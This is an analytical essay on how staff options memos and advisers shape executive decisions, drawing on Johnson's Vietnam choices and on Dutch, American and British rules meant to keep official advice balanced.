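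The model has one official, but Nixon had many, and Kissinger stood between him and most of them. Kissinger's e was very high because the departments studied the questions for him and sent him the results. Haig's arrangement would also have kept Nixon's E low. Reading more helps a principal overrule an adviser only if it gives him information the adviser did not select. Nixon could have spent every evening on papers Kissinger had chosen and still have had little basis for rejecting Kissinger's recommendation. Johnson had more to go on in July 1965, with four unreconciled papers and a long-standing critic in the room. He had learned enough from the papers to ask whether the war was winnable, but not enough to answer the question himself.

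## Do the memos decide, or does the executive?

Lyndon Johnson could have sided with George Ball in 1965 and given up the war in Vietnam, and McGeorge Bundy thought the government would have gone along. In his 1969 interview for the LBJ Presidential Library, Bundy imagined Johnson telling his advisers that if staying meant a couple of hundred thousand troops and permanent bombing, he would go with Ball. "Whatever the President decides will stick," Bundy said. He and Robert McNamara had seen both Kennedy and Johnson make decisions that were not quite what they had advised, and he thought it would have been most improper to make trouble over a decision to side with Ball.

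If Bundy was right, his cover note suggesting that Johnson hear Ball out and then reject Ball's proposal influenced Johnson only as much as he let it. The same may be true of most staff papers. An official can pick the options and write the summary, but the executive he works for can ignore the paper, ask for another or fire him.

Bundy had a reason to stress the president's freedom, since it left Johnson, who had just retired, with more of the responsibility for the war. But he did not disown his own advice, and he mentioned a limit on that freedom. He said the military would have opposed withdrawal very strongly, and that neither Kennedy nor Johnson felt able simply to tell the generals what to do, as Truman and Eisenhower had. Kennedy had won his election narrowly, and Johnson, as a senator, had watched many people take on the armed services and very few survive.

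### Why presidents can overrule their staff

Political scientists were making the case for the president's power soon after Allison published his models of the Cuban missile crisis. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, bring together the main objections and add their own. (Hammond also wrote the paper on how organisation charts affect decisions.)

Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that the president chooses most of the important officials and sets the rules they work under. The people he appoints will share his values more than a random group of candidates would. If he spends time on an issue, he can force the departments to bring him alternatives, and even when he ignores it they hesitate to do anything that might anger him. Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often see the world in much the same way. When American presidents sent troops to Korea and the Dominican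 Republic, their advisers agreed on the need for force once they had concluded that nothing less would work. Over Cuba and Vietnam, only one or two advisers questioned the need for force. Art thought that when advisers do split, the president has more room to do as he likes, because he will have allies whichever side he takes.

These arguments suggest that officials may instead have left withdrawal out of the 1964 Vietnam options papers because they knew Johnson had, in effect, already rejected it. Bundy recalled that Johnson, in the first days of his presidency, told Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, that he was not about to be the first American president to lose a war.

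Bendor and Hammond mainly attack Allison's Model III, which makes the president only the strongest of several bargainers. They ask why he would bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. Bargaining hurts a superior because if he wins, everyone sees how unequal the contest was, and if he loses, he looks weak. Either way he has admitted that his subordinates may have aims of their own. Bendor and Hammond think a president would avoid bargaining if he could, and that he usually can unless his subordinates have powerful friends outside the executive branch or know much more than he does. Johnson's generals had friends in Congress, which is partly why he worried about them.

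The missile crisis does not fit the bargaining model very well either. Allison gives no evidence that the blockade was an unintended result, or that Kennedy wanted anything else. Dean Acheson, who failed to talk Kennedy into an air strike, came away certain that Kennedy was in charge. The advisers argued, but they may have shared an aim and disagreed about how to achieve it. People in that position try to persuade each other and have less reason to trade concessions.

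Bendor and Hammond also find that few of Model III's predictions follow from its assumptions. The model includes officials' jobs, personalities, past commitments, debts and more, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. During the crisis, for example, McNamara at first took a fairly dovish position, although many of the officers under him were hawks. This counts against the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, but Allison lists so many other influences on an official's position that the example doesn't refute his model.

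This criticism gives reason to be less sure of Allison's view that presidents merely preside over bureaucratic bargains, but it does much less to weaken the claim that memos steer decisions. Allison also wrote that organisations try to control choices by "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes". Bendor and Hammond quote this passage to show that he blurred the line between two of his models, but they do not dispute that organisations do this.

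Bendor and Hammond also accept that officials can gain influence from what they know. They argue that this influence is greatest when the president does not realise he is ignorant, and that officials will then avoid bargaining because it would alert him. The officials have to use subtler methods, and leaving an option out of a memo is an obvious one. Bendor and Hammond also cite Kohl, who in 1975 tested several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear views on it. If so, memos would have the most influence on the matters the president cares least about, although a subject he neglects, such as pandemic planning, can turn out to be important.

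### Knowing the odds in Vietnam

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* that the trouble with Vietnam policy lay in an aim that nearly all officials shared, not in the advice they gave the president. In their account, officials gave him a fair picture of the odds and a reasonable range of opinion, and presidents and most of their advisers knew that the steps they were taking would probably not win the war. Each president thought that losing South Vietnam would do too much damage, abroad and at home, and did roughly what he needed to do to avoid it. Vietnam may therefore be weaker evidence for the power of memos than it looks, even though all three options that Johnson's staff gave him in late 1964 led to more pressure on the North.

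Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the Pentagon Papers and then leaked them, made a similar argument in his 1971 essay on what he called the quagmire myth. He found that the internal papers were often much gloomier than the popular account, in which optimistic advisers drew presidents into the war one small step at a time, promising each time that the next would be enough. In 1961, for instance, senior officials warned Kennedy that even the combat troops Maxwell Taylor had recommended would probably not be decisive. Kennedy sent more advisers and equipment but not the troops. Ellsberg thought presidents were following a simple rule of not losing South Vietnam before the next election and doing as little as possible beyond that.

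The 1965 papers mostly support this. Ball told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory, and McNamara, who wanted to send the troops, expected a long war of attrition. But Gelb and Ellsberg had worked on the same secret study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The study's historians also thought that the 1964 papers gave Johnson no real choice.

Both judgments can be right. A president can know that his policy will probably fail and still see no better option on paper. Bundy said the great difficulty with the arguments against escalation was that their supporters could not produce a good scenario in which the Americans did anything but lose and accept defeat. Perhaps none existed. But Ball made most of that case with little help while whole departments worked out how to bomb the North, so Johnson was comparing detailed plans with one man's proposal.

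### What an executive cannot overrule

Krasner's argument about appointments works best when a president knows, as he fills the posts, which questions will come up. But Dean Rusk, McNamara and Bundy were all Kennedy's choices, and Johnson kept them after the assassination. When Johnson made his own appointments, he often cared about other things. Bundy says he wanted men in Saigon of "eminent, nonpartisan respectability" who would give him no trouble. At the end of 1965 Bundy sent Johnson a memo on who might succeed him as national security adviser. It listed many people but did not mention whether any of them supported the war. Bundy said he would certainly have considered their views on the war a year or two later. Bundy's own first choice may well have been Bill Moyers, a White House aide who he guessed was wary of the war. Johnson appointed Walt Rostow, who firmly supported it.

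A president can shut out an adviser he disagrees with, but he then loses an opinion he might need. Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey spoke against escalation in 1965.

Overruling the staff is harder, because leaders can only overrule what they know about. British ministers before the pandemic could not ask why a large system for testing and tracing was missing from their papers if they had never heard of one. Lyndon Johnson had heard of withdrawal from Vietnam but had no worked-out plan for it. Barack Obama knew to insist on seeing the smaller plan for Afghanistan because General Cartwright had worked on it with Joe Biden. Presidents have the authority Krasner describes, but they often need an insider to tell them when to use it.

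### Nine recommendations in ten

Suppose a historian finds from a president's files that, in 100 choices between two courses, the president took the one his staff recommended 90 times. The memos may have changed his choice 40 times, if he would have picked the recommended course only 50 times without them, or never, if he would have made the same choices anyway.

In the first case, the staff recommend what they think best and know little of what the president wants. Of their 100 recommendations, 50 happen to match his opinion, and he accepts all of those. He also accepts 40 of the other 50 because the memos persuade him. In the second case, the staff know him well, and 90 of their 100 recommendations are for what he already wants. He accepts those and rejects the other ten.

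| In 100 decisions | Staff recommend what they think best | Staff recommend what he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations he already agreed with | 50 | 90 |
| Recommendations he disagreed with | 50 | 10 |
| Disagreed with, but accepted | 40 | 0 |
| All recommendations accepted | 90 | 90 |

The president accepted 90% of the recommendations in both cases, so the acceptance rate cannot show who decided. The historian needs to know what he thought before he read each memo. She could then look only at the recommendations he initially disliked, which he accepted 80% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

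The files can also mislead her because staff do not send every proposal. Ball's plan for a six-power conference, for example, apparently never got past Rusk. Suppose the staff in this example had held back another 30 proposals because they expected the president to refuse them. He would have influenced what happened to all 30 without reading them. If the staff were right, he would have accepted 90 out of 130, or 69%, had they sent them all.

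Staff also adapt the form of a paper to the reader. Bundy left his list of successors unranked because, he said, ranking them "was not a way of getting anything to happen with Lyndon Johnson". Someone who found the list without his explanation might think he had no preference.

The decision to bomb North Vietnam shows how hard it is to tell whether a memo changed an executive's mind. Bundy was visiting South Vietnam in February 1965 when the Viet Cong attacked the American base at Pleiku. He came home with a long memo recommending selective bombing of the North, and the bombing soon began. Johnson may have already made up his mind, though the archive makes the memo look decisive. When he read it on the night Bundy returned, he said, "Well, isn't that all decided?" Bundy was so surprised that he could not remember what he had answered. A reporter who talked to Johnson that year also came away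 with the impression that he had settled on the bombing well before Pleiku.

Bundy's memo may therefore have changed nothing. Yet Johnson had accepted the bombing in principle on 1 December, when his advisers brought him their two-phase plan, and he may have been thinking of that decision. If so, his opinion came from an earlier staff paper. He may also have made up his mind before anyone wrote that paper. Bundy thought it was terribly hard to tell when Johnson had decided something, although he had worked for Johnson every day.

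### Hawks and doves in the room

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) study 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, rather than single cases. They ask whether a meeting was more likely to end in a hostile decision when hawks did more of the talking. Hawks here are people inclined to think that force works and is justified, and doves are people inclined to doubt it.

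The researchers first had to identify the hawks without using the positions people took in the meetings. They turned to Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite answered fifteen questions on matters such as containing communism by force. They trained a program to predict the answers from facts such as the respondent's party, education, decade of birth and military service, and used it to score each of the 1,134 people who had spoken in the meetings. They also adjusted the scores for party, because Democrats had been more hawkish than Republicans in the early Cold War.

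The scores did predict what people said. Someone more hawkish than 80% of the speakers was 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than someone more hawkish than only 20%. Schub, who co-wrote the study, had found in his work on crises that an adviser's department did not reliably predict the policy he supported, so an adviser's own disposition apparently matters more than his post.

The researchers then counted decisions about adversaries and found 702 hostile ones, from threats to the use of force, and 248 cooperative ones. They compared meetings with similar agendas and similar numbers of people from each department, and accounted for recent disputes and American military strength. They gave more weight to advisers who spoke more often.

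| Whose hawkishness changes | Hostile decisions per meeting at the lowest score | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The advisers | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| The president | 0.26 | 0.28 |

With the most dovish advisers, about one meeting in seven would produce a hostile decision, and with the most hawkish, about three in seven would. The president's own score made almost no difference. That second result is weaker because the study covers only eight presidents, so a single unusual one could hide a real effect. Eisenhower also accounts for 44% of the decisions, since he used formal meetings much more than the others did.

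If presidents chose advisers who shared their values, as Krasner argued, advisers' hawkishness would vary mostly from one administration to the next. But differences between administrations accounted for only 4 to 18% of the variation, and the rest was among people serving the same president. The scores come from biographies, however, and two people with similar careers can have quite different opinions. A president who chooses people for their opinions could still end up with advisers whose scores vary widely.

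Presidents also seemed to want advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of a president's contributions asked others for information, ideas or recommendations, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions may have been for show. Johnson asked for Ball's contrary opinion in front of the elder statesmen, and it is hard to know how much he wanted it.

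Comparing meetings held under the same president removes differences between, say, Truman and Carter, but the inference problem remains because a president's feelings change from day to day. After an attack such as Pleiku, he may want to hit back and call in the generals, who then do most of the talking. That meeting would count as evidence that hawkish advisers produce hostile decisions, even if the president had made his decision before they arrived.

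Because presidents choose whom to invite to meetings, the researchers ran a second test that ignored attendance. For each of 501 months, they took the average hawkishness of the most senior advisers and counted the military disputes the United States entered. Months with more hawkish advisers again had more disputes. This rules out the choice of guests as the explanation, but a president who wants a tougher policy may still appoint tougher people to carry it out, and the other side can also start a dispute.

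The study covers only what advisers said in meetings the president attended, so it does not capture a president reading alone at Camp David. If a hawkish adviser wrote the paper under discussion, part of his influence may have come from the paper, and the study cannot separate that from the influence of what he said in the meeting.

### What the experiments add

An experiment can avoid the problem because the researcher decides who receives which advice. In *The Influence of Advisers on Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Redd (2002) tested how advisers affect people working through a foreign policy scenario, and traced how they searched for information before deciding. The participants were very alert to the political consequences of their choice. Political advice affected both how they handled the rest of the information and what they chose.

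Christensen and Redd (2004), in *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, examined whether it matters who gives political advice by comparing advisers from government organisations who included politics in their advice with a separate political adviser. Political evaluations influenced the decision makers in a way the researchers call noncompensatory, meaning that a good mark on something else does not make up for a bad mark on politics.

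In the ferry memo, suppose that the minister gives each option marks out of ten.

| Option | Service | Saving | Politics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the subsidy | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Renew at half the rate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

If she adds up the scores, she ends the subsidy. If she first rules out any option that scores below 4 for politics, she renews it at half the rate, however much ending it would save. An official who wants the half rate could therefore influence her decision more with one sentence about angry islanders than with a page on the costs. Lawrence Summers applied much the same political test to the $1.2 trillion stimulus.

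Politics is what a minister knows best. She can rate an option's politics herself and may dismiss the official's rating. A participant in an experiment with an invented scenario has only the information the researcher supplies and no constituents to call. The experiments support the view that advice can cause a choice, but they are less useful for judging how often it does so with a politician who has spent years forming her own opinions.

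### Leaders who shut their officials out

An executive who distrusts officials can exclude them from the decision. *Organizing Mistrust* (Tallo 2025) compares six leaders in India, the United States and Turkey to explain when leaders do this. Officials bring expertise and knowledge of what governments have tried before, but they can also leak, withhold information or fail to carry out orders. Tallo argues that a leader's choice between competence and control depends on trust, and that leaders trust officials less when they see themselves as a different kind of person from those in the foreign policy establishment.

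Political strength matters too, because leaders need it to fight the bureaucracy. Indira Gandhi at first kept policy away from India's officials, then made the bureaucracy itself more political as she grew stronger. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan did much the same in Turkey as his power became secure. Nixon insulated his policy from officials he thought would sabotage it, while George H.W. Bush trusted his officials and included them. Trust was not the only factor, however. Manmohan Singh was an inclusive prime minister, but he went around India's bureaucracy on sensitive subjects, and Jimmy Carter sometimes excluded the State Department when he was in conflict with it.

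These leaders had a lot of say over whose papers they read, which supports Krasner, but they still relied on papers. Nixon avoided the State Department's slant by relying on Kissinger, who then decided what reached him. Gandhi and Erdoğan could appoint loyalists, who have more reason than career diplomats to recommend what the leader already wants. Tallo's cases help trace how a leader's distrust led to a new organisation, but six leaders are too few to show how common each pattern is.

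Two recent surveys of the research reach similar conclusions. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, sorts the ways officials exert influence by how centralised decisions are and by what leaders look for when they select people. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, conclude that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis but also design the process that limits the advisers' influence. On this view, a president has the most control when he sets up his office and less when a particular memo arrives.

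### Evidence that would separate the two

The most direct evidence would be a record of what the executive thought before the memo came. Trump provided one by accident when he rejected killing Qassem Soleimani and then chose it a few days later, so the list of options alone cannot explain the choice. A tape, a diary or a note to an aide can also show what an executive thought beforehand. But an earlier memo may have produced even a clearly recorded opinion, as with Johnson's remark about the bombing.

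Researchers could also look for unwelcome advice that succeeded. Late in 1965 McNamara and Bundy urged Johnson to pause the bombing to see whether North Vietnam would negotiate. According to Bundy, Johnson argued back and forth and seemed to reject the idea, then suddenly adopted it and sent envoys around the world to talk about peace. Bundy believed that Johnson had been considering the idea all along, so his apparent refusal may have been a way of testing it rather than a position his staff persuaded him to abandon.

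Routine decisions allow a cleaner test. Suppose two officials take turns, strictly by date, writing up appeals from people who have lost a licence, and the same minister decides every case. The two officials' appeals should be similar on average, and the minister's opinions are the same for both. If she grants 60 of the first official's 100 appeals and 45 of the second's, the difference probably comes from how they write. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in thirty, and a few hundred more cases would make the result clearer. A department could also randomize the order of the options in each memo.

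Nobody can run such a test on decisions about war, because a president makes only a handful of them, each different from the last, and some of the thinking goes unrecorded. Bundy recalled that Johnson wanted to present the 1965 troop decision in his own way and did much of his deliberating with one person at a time. Although Bundy had handled the papers and attended the meetings, he called himself a poor witness on how the decision took shape and thought only Johnson and McNamara could really explain it.

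## Rules meant to keep options memos fair

Governments have made rules against slanted memos without knowing how often a memo changes a decision. Some rules require drafters to include certain information, such as every department's objections. Others put a neutral official in charge of the papers, appoint someone to disagree, or require the advice to be published afterwards. Officials can often get around a rule by moving the awkward part of their advice somewhere the rule does not cover. The Dutch government paid researchers to study the effects of its rule, but the evidence on most of the others comes largely from people who ran the system.

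### Disagreement in writing

Under Dwight Eisenhower, the Planning Board of the National Security Council drafted the council's papers. Its members came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Treasury, the CIA and other agencies, and met three times a week. When they disagreed about a passage, they were supposed to write the rival views into the draft as a "split" rather than look for wording that everyone could accept. Each member also had a standing appointment with the head of his department before the council met, so the department heads arrived knowing what the disagreement was about.

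This rule forbids removing dissenting views from a paper, as somebody did around 30 November 1964 when the summary of the Joint Chiefs' differing views was cut from Lyndon Johnson's Vietnam paper. Disagreements did reach Eisenhower's council. In January 1956 his special assistant, Dillon Anderson, explained one about stockpiling strategic materials, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). Two years later Robert Cutler, who held the job both before and after Anderson, planned part of a meeting on basic security policy around the disagreements. His *Draft Briefing Note for 364th NSC Meeting* set aside time for five economic paragraphs on which the board had split, and scheduled the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs to give their views aloud on two others.

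Members could still settle differences among themselves before a draft left the board. The State Department's *Foreign Policy under President Eisenhower*, part of a history the department has since retired, describes the board as settling differences before a paper reached the council. Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee made a similar complaint around 1960. The board probably settled most points and sent up the ones it couldn't. But a finished paper does not show how many disagreements its drafters settled, or who gave way.

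Eisenhower had a different complaint, that the council tended to argue about the drafting instead of the issues. Cutler defended written papers to him because discussion without them tended not to be responsible, but admitted his own "lack of skill" in drawing out "the issue, rather than the text which expresses the issue". A split can encourage this problem. If one department writes that the government "will" support the ferry and another writes "may", the minister can spend the meeting choosing between the two words without asking whether the islands need a different kind of transport.

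John F. Kennedy abolished the board early in 1961, a couple of months before the Bay of Pigs. Keeping it might not have prevented the failed invasion. In the CIA's *Intelligence Foundation for Policy*, Cutler recalls chairing 504 meetings of the board but also representing Eisenhower on a separate small group that considered special operations, and a secret landing in Cuba would have gone to a group like that.

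### Options that are feasible and different

American military staffs usually develop several courses of action for their commander, and they have a test to screen out straw options. According to the Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a course must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete before anyone adopts it. The Army uses the same five criteria. A suitable course would accomplish the mission, a feasible one is possible with the time and forces available, and an acceptable one is worth its cost and risk. A distinguishable course differs significantly from the others, and a complete one covers the whole operation. The commander may add other criteria, such as a limit on casualties.

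These tests would have ruled out the 85,000-troop option on Obama's Afghanistan list as not feasible, and would have shown that Options B and C for Vietnam were too similar. But killing Qassem Soleimani was feasible and quite different from the other options on Donald Trump's list, so the tests would have excluded it only if the staff had judged the risk unacceptable.

The tests are easy to evade because the staff apply them to their own work. Officers still complain of "throwaway" courses of action, which a tired staff writes to fill out a list when it has already chosen the one it wants. Such a course can meet all five tests on paper if nobody examines it closely. The complaint is anecdotal, and nobody can count throwaways without knowing what the staff intended. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in a handbook that errors made early in planning cause more trouble as planning continues.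 An alternative that nobody took seriously could easily contain such errors, and the staff would discover them only after the commander chose it.

The tests can also give a drafter a respectable reason to remove an option. Suitability depends on how the staff define the mission, and withdrawal could never have suited the mission the Vietnam Working Group set itself in 1964. Admiral Mullen's objection to sending only 20,000 troops to Afghanistan amounted to saying that the plan was unsuitable.

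Staffs then often compare the surviving courses by ranking them on each criterion, multiplying each rank by the criterion's weight, and choosing the course with the lowest total. In the ferry case, suppose service to the islanders matters more than cost, so it should count double. An official used to low numbers being good might give service the lower weight by mistake.

| Option | Rank for service | Rank for cost | Total if service counts double | Total if cost counts double |
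|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew in full | 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Renew at half the rate | 2 | 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The error reverses the recommendation, and a minister who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect it. In April 2016 the U.S. Army revised its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight these criteria. It has since moved the planning process to another manual and kept the five tests.

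### A neutral manager

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, thought that no test of the paper would be enough without someone to look after the process. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) argued that a president should use the disagreements among his officials instead of suppressing them, but that the debate needed management to keep it balanced. He drew up a list of ways in which advice to presidents had failed:

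- The president and his advisers agree too quickly on the problem and the response.
- Advisers disagree, but not over the full range of options.
- Nobody speaks for an unpopular option.
- Advisers settle their differences privately and bring the president a unanimous recommendation.
- Advisers agree that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him.
- The president depends on a single channel of information.
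- Only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions.
- An adviser raises a doubt and the president asks nobody to look into it.
- The president trusts a consensus without asking how his advisers reached it.

Several of these apply to the Bay of Pigs, and Johnson's advisers settled their differences privately in late 1964. Some of George's other cases are open to dispute. In November 1950 American officials worried that General MacArthur's advance in Korea would bring China fully into the war, but by the usual account none of them pressed President Truman to stop it. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, seems to have become fairly optimistic by 21 November, which George attributes to Chinese forces having seemed to vanish from the battlefield. If he is right, Acheson kept quiet partly because he had stopped worrying.

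George wanted a "custodian" of the process, who would strengthen weaker advocates, bring in people to argue for neglected options, open new channels of information and arrange independent checks on assumptions. To do this fairly, the custodian could not push policies of his own. Cutler came fairly close to this. A former NSC staff member quoted by George recalled that, with one exception, Eisenhower's special assistants were not experts in foreign affairs or defence and were not, by and large, "independent sources of power and advice".

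McGeorge Bundy was an expert, but observers disagreed about whether he was neutral. In one account of the dispute over a nuclear fleet that the NATO allies would run jointly, he was protecting Johnson's freedom to choose. In others, he secretly opposed the fleet and had been waiting for the right time to act. His conduct was much the same in each account. A president would have the same difficulty telling whether his custodian is neutral, because a biased custodian who opposes a plan will also ask for more options.

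A fair debate can still be poorly informed. George thought the 1954 debate over American intervention in Indochina was unusually vigorous, but found that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their arguments. General Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, opposed intervention and had ordered a detailed study, but it apparently arrived after Eisenhower had decided. George acknowledged that his evidence covered only a special class of foreign policy decisions.

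Gerald Ford's Economic Policy Board, set up in 1974, is the usual example of a custodian who did the job well. Its executive committee met on most working days. William Seidman, the executive director, was supposed to be an honest broker, and the board's papers gave Ford the options with his advisers' positions on them. Roger Porter, the board's executive secretary, described the system in a 1980 book, with detailed cases including a grain agreement with the Soviet Union and limits on imported shoes. His account is favourable, and he had helped to run the system he was judging.

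The board ended when Ford left office. Bill Clinton set up the National Economic Council in 1993 with a similar duty to broker advice. Lawrence Summers was about to become its director when he cut Christina Romer's largest option from the stimulus memo. He may have thought that protecting the president-elect from an impractical number was part of the job.

Presidents also have to want a custodian. Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, argues that they choose advisers' roles to suit how they process information, handle conflict and keep control. A president who hates arguments is unlikely to keep an official whose job is to start them. Prescribing George's system assumes that a president will adapt to something that may not suit him.

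### An appointed dissenter

An easier rule is to assign someone to argue against the favoured option. Nobody then has to risk their career by volunteering, and the decision-maker always hears some objection. In 1970 a State Department task force recommended such an adversary system for the department. It said a major weakness in the department's organisation was the lack of any way to subject policy to "the challenge of an adversary view".

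James Thomson, the aide who wrote up Johnson's meeting of 19 November 1964, criticized the use of devil's advocates in *The Atlantic* in 1968, after he had left government. He thought the administration had "domesticated" its dissenters. Once George Ball had a reputation as the in-house devil's advocate, his colleagues could hear him out, feel that they had considered the case for leaving Vietnam, and carry on. Thomson wrote that Johnson used to greet Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". George Reedy, Johnson's former press secretary, also thought that devil's advocates did little good.

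Ball was a poor example of an appointed dissenter in one respect, since he meant what he said. His colleagues discounted his arguments because they saw him as playing a role. But the role may also have protected him. Hubert Humphrey, who had no such role, lost his place in the discussions when he dissented.

Experiments give some support to Thomson's doubt. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one member was assigned to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. The participants were not officials, and their decisions had no consequences for them. But a minister who wants the case against a ferry subsidy would probably do better to find an official who believes it than to assign someone to argue it.

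Intelligence agencies still assign people to challenge their conclusions. The American intelligence reform act of 2004 requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies do "red-team" analysis, which tests their own conclusions. Israeli military intelligence set up a standing devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of October 1973, and still had it when Hamas attacked by surprise in October 2023. One failure is weak evidence against the unit, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

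### Publishing the advice

The Netherlands has gone further than most countries in publishing what officials tell ministers. A parliamentary inquiry found that the state had treated thousands of parents unjustly over childcare benefits, and the cabinet responded in January 2021 by promising more openness. On 1 July 2021 it began attaching officials' decision notes to some of the documents it sends to parliament, and since 20 September 2022 it has attached them to all such documents. A decision note should contain the considerations, alternatives, facts and risks that officials put to the minister. The government can withhold parts whose publication would harm state security or diplomacy, and can leave out purely procedural notes.

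The rule is meant to stop a minister from presenting a choice as the only sensible one when his officials had told him otherwise. *Hoe wordt het openbaar maken van beslisnota's ervaren?* ("How do people experience the publication of decision notes?"; van Giesen, Elshout and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey for the interior ministry of 483 officials and 71 members of parliament and parliamentary staff. It also draws on interviews with 18 people, including two former ministers.

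Of the parliamentary users, 79% thought the note they had in mind added something to the document it came with, and 66% had used it. One staff member had read a letter in which a minister blamed the pause in an infrastructure project on money, nitrogen limits and a lack of capacity. He learned from the note that money had been the deciding factor. A member of parliament described notes on the taxation of wealth that gave the arguments for both the course officials had advised and the different one the minister had chosen.

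Many officials had also changed what they wrote. The researchers asked them how much they agreed with several statements about the effect of knowing that notes become public.

| Because notes become public, I have at times… | Slightly agree | Agree | Strongly agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worded advice more cautiously | 27% | 34% | 14% | 75% |
| felt inhibited in giving internal advice | 21% | 22% | 10% | 53% |
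| strategically left information out of a note | 15% | 26% | 10% | 51% |

Someone who had left something out once in three years could agree with the last line, so it does not mean that officials slant half of all notes. The researchers extended the survey several times because too few people replied, and people could pass the link to colleagues, so those with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Nobody had asked the same questions before 2021. Officials were already cautious in writing before then, because journalists could request their memos under the openness law. Even so, it is striking that so many officials admitted to leaving things out in a study their own government had ordered.

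The information officials leave out mostly reaches the minister in other ways. Officials described giving sensitive advice by telephone, in conversation, or on a post-it note, and one said that a director had suggested listing the options' disadvantages in a separate document. One explained that officials would once have written that a party was dead against a proposal, but now write that earlier debates have shown the party does not favour it.

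Another official gave a hypothetical example in which several ministries discuss three options and settle on the first because the finance ministry finds the second too expensive. The note should record this. But the finance ministry answers to a minister, so the objection would look like a quarrel within the cabinet, and the drafters have to leave it out. Parliament then never learns why the cabinet rejected the second option. Eisenhower's board could record its disagreements partly because its papers were secret.

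Moving advice off paper can also harm the minister. One former minister told the researchers that conflicts no longer appeared in the notes, which made decisions harder, although the information still reached him by telephone or other means. A warning given by telephone does not go through clearance, so colleagues who never see it cannot correct it. The other former minister thought the notes had hardly changed, except that officials perhaps wrote more carefully. Some officials liked publication because it showed that they had given independent advice, and 73% felt that their managers backed them when they offered a dissenting view. Several blamed managers more than authors for removing warnings on the way up, a complaint drafters have also made in other countries that have no publication rule.

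In July 2025 officials at the interior ministry sent their minister the study with a two-page note, *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief over rapport onderzoek actieve openbaarmaking beslisnota's* (BZK, 2025). They told her that decision notes were generally complete and that there was "sometimes" reluctance to include information, but they left out all the percentages. The summary is defensible, since most respondents had called their notes complete. But a minister who read only the note would not have learned that half the officials surveyed had deliberately omitted something. The ministry published both documents, so readers can compare them.

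That note asked the minister to agree to a letter and sign it, and offered no alternative. The note in *Beantwoording Eerste Kamervragen over diverse onderwerpen Wet open overheid* (2026), which the ministry published with its answers to the Dutch Senate that July, did the same. Officials told the researchers that the real discussion often takes place in notes on earlier drafts, so a ministry that publishes only the final note can follow the rule and reveal very little. Parliament sometimes asks for more. According to a note of June 2026, *Toezeggingen n.a.v. plenaire behandeling wetsvoorstel Open datarichtlijn*, the letter it accompanies describes the policy options at length because members had requested it.

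Papers that do not accompany a document to parliament can take much longer to become public. In 2024 Marjolein Faber, then asylum minister, wanted to use emergency powers to suspend parts of the immigration law. Hart van Nederland's *Ambtenaren geloofden niet in noodplan Faber* reports that her officials wrote the justification she had asked for but told her it was not sufficient. They saw no clear statistical link between the number of asylum seekers and the pressure on public services. The coalition eventually dropped the plan. A news agency requested the justification in November 2024, and the ministry took a year and a half to decide, although the law allows about six weeks.

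Since 2019 New Zealand's government has had to release cabinet papers within 30 working days of the cabinet's final decision, unless there is a good reason not to. The minister has already put his name to a cabinet paper, so publishing it reveals less of his disagreement with officials, and less of the advice he rejected, than publishing a Dutch note might. Researchers at University College London who studied the British freedom of information act in 2010 found little evidence that it had made officials less candid. Some of the difference from the Netherlands may be because British officials know that somebody might request a memo one day, whereas Dutch officials know that parliament will probably receive theirs with the minister's letter.

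### What a cabinet must see

The rules described so far mostly protect a single decision-maker, but ministers who share responsibility for a decision can also be left without the papers. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave Tony Blair a long written opinion that set out arguments for and against the view that the United Nations had already authorised the use of force. Ten days later the cabinet received only his short public statement that the war would be lawful. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in July 2016, found no record of any substantive discussion of the law when the cabinet met, and concluded that ministers should have known about the uncertainties. Australian ministers were in a similar position with the Robodebt proposal, although Blair's colleagues at least knew that a legal question existed.

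Chilcot also thought that a group of ministers should have discussed the policy at several earlier points, using advice that senior officials from the departments had agreed on. Requiring agreed advice could bring back the problem that splits were meant to solve, unless officials also record where they differ.

The government responded with what officials call the Chilcot checklist, which the Ministry of Defence published in a handbook in 2018. Its ten headings, including the national interest, the options and the legal basis, are meant to prompt the people preparing a national security decision to cover each one. An official can still fill in the options heading with two bad options and a good one, as with the Army's tests. The checklist was also made for military and security decisions, so it may not apply to subjects such as pandemic planning.

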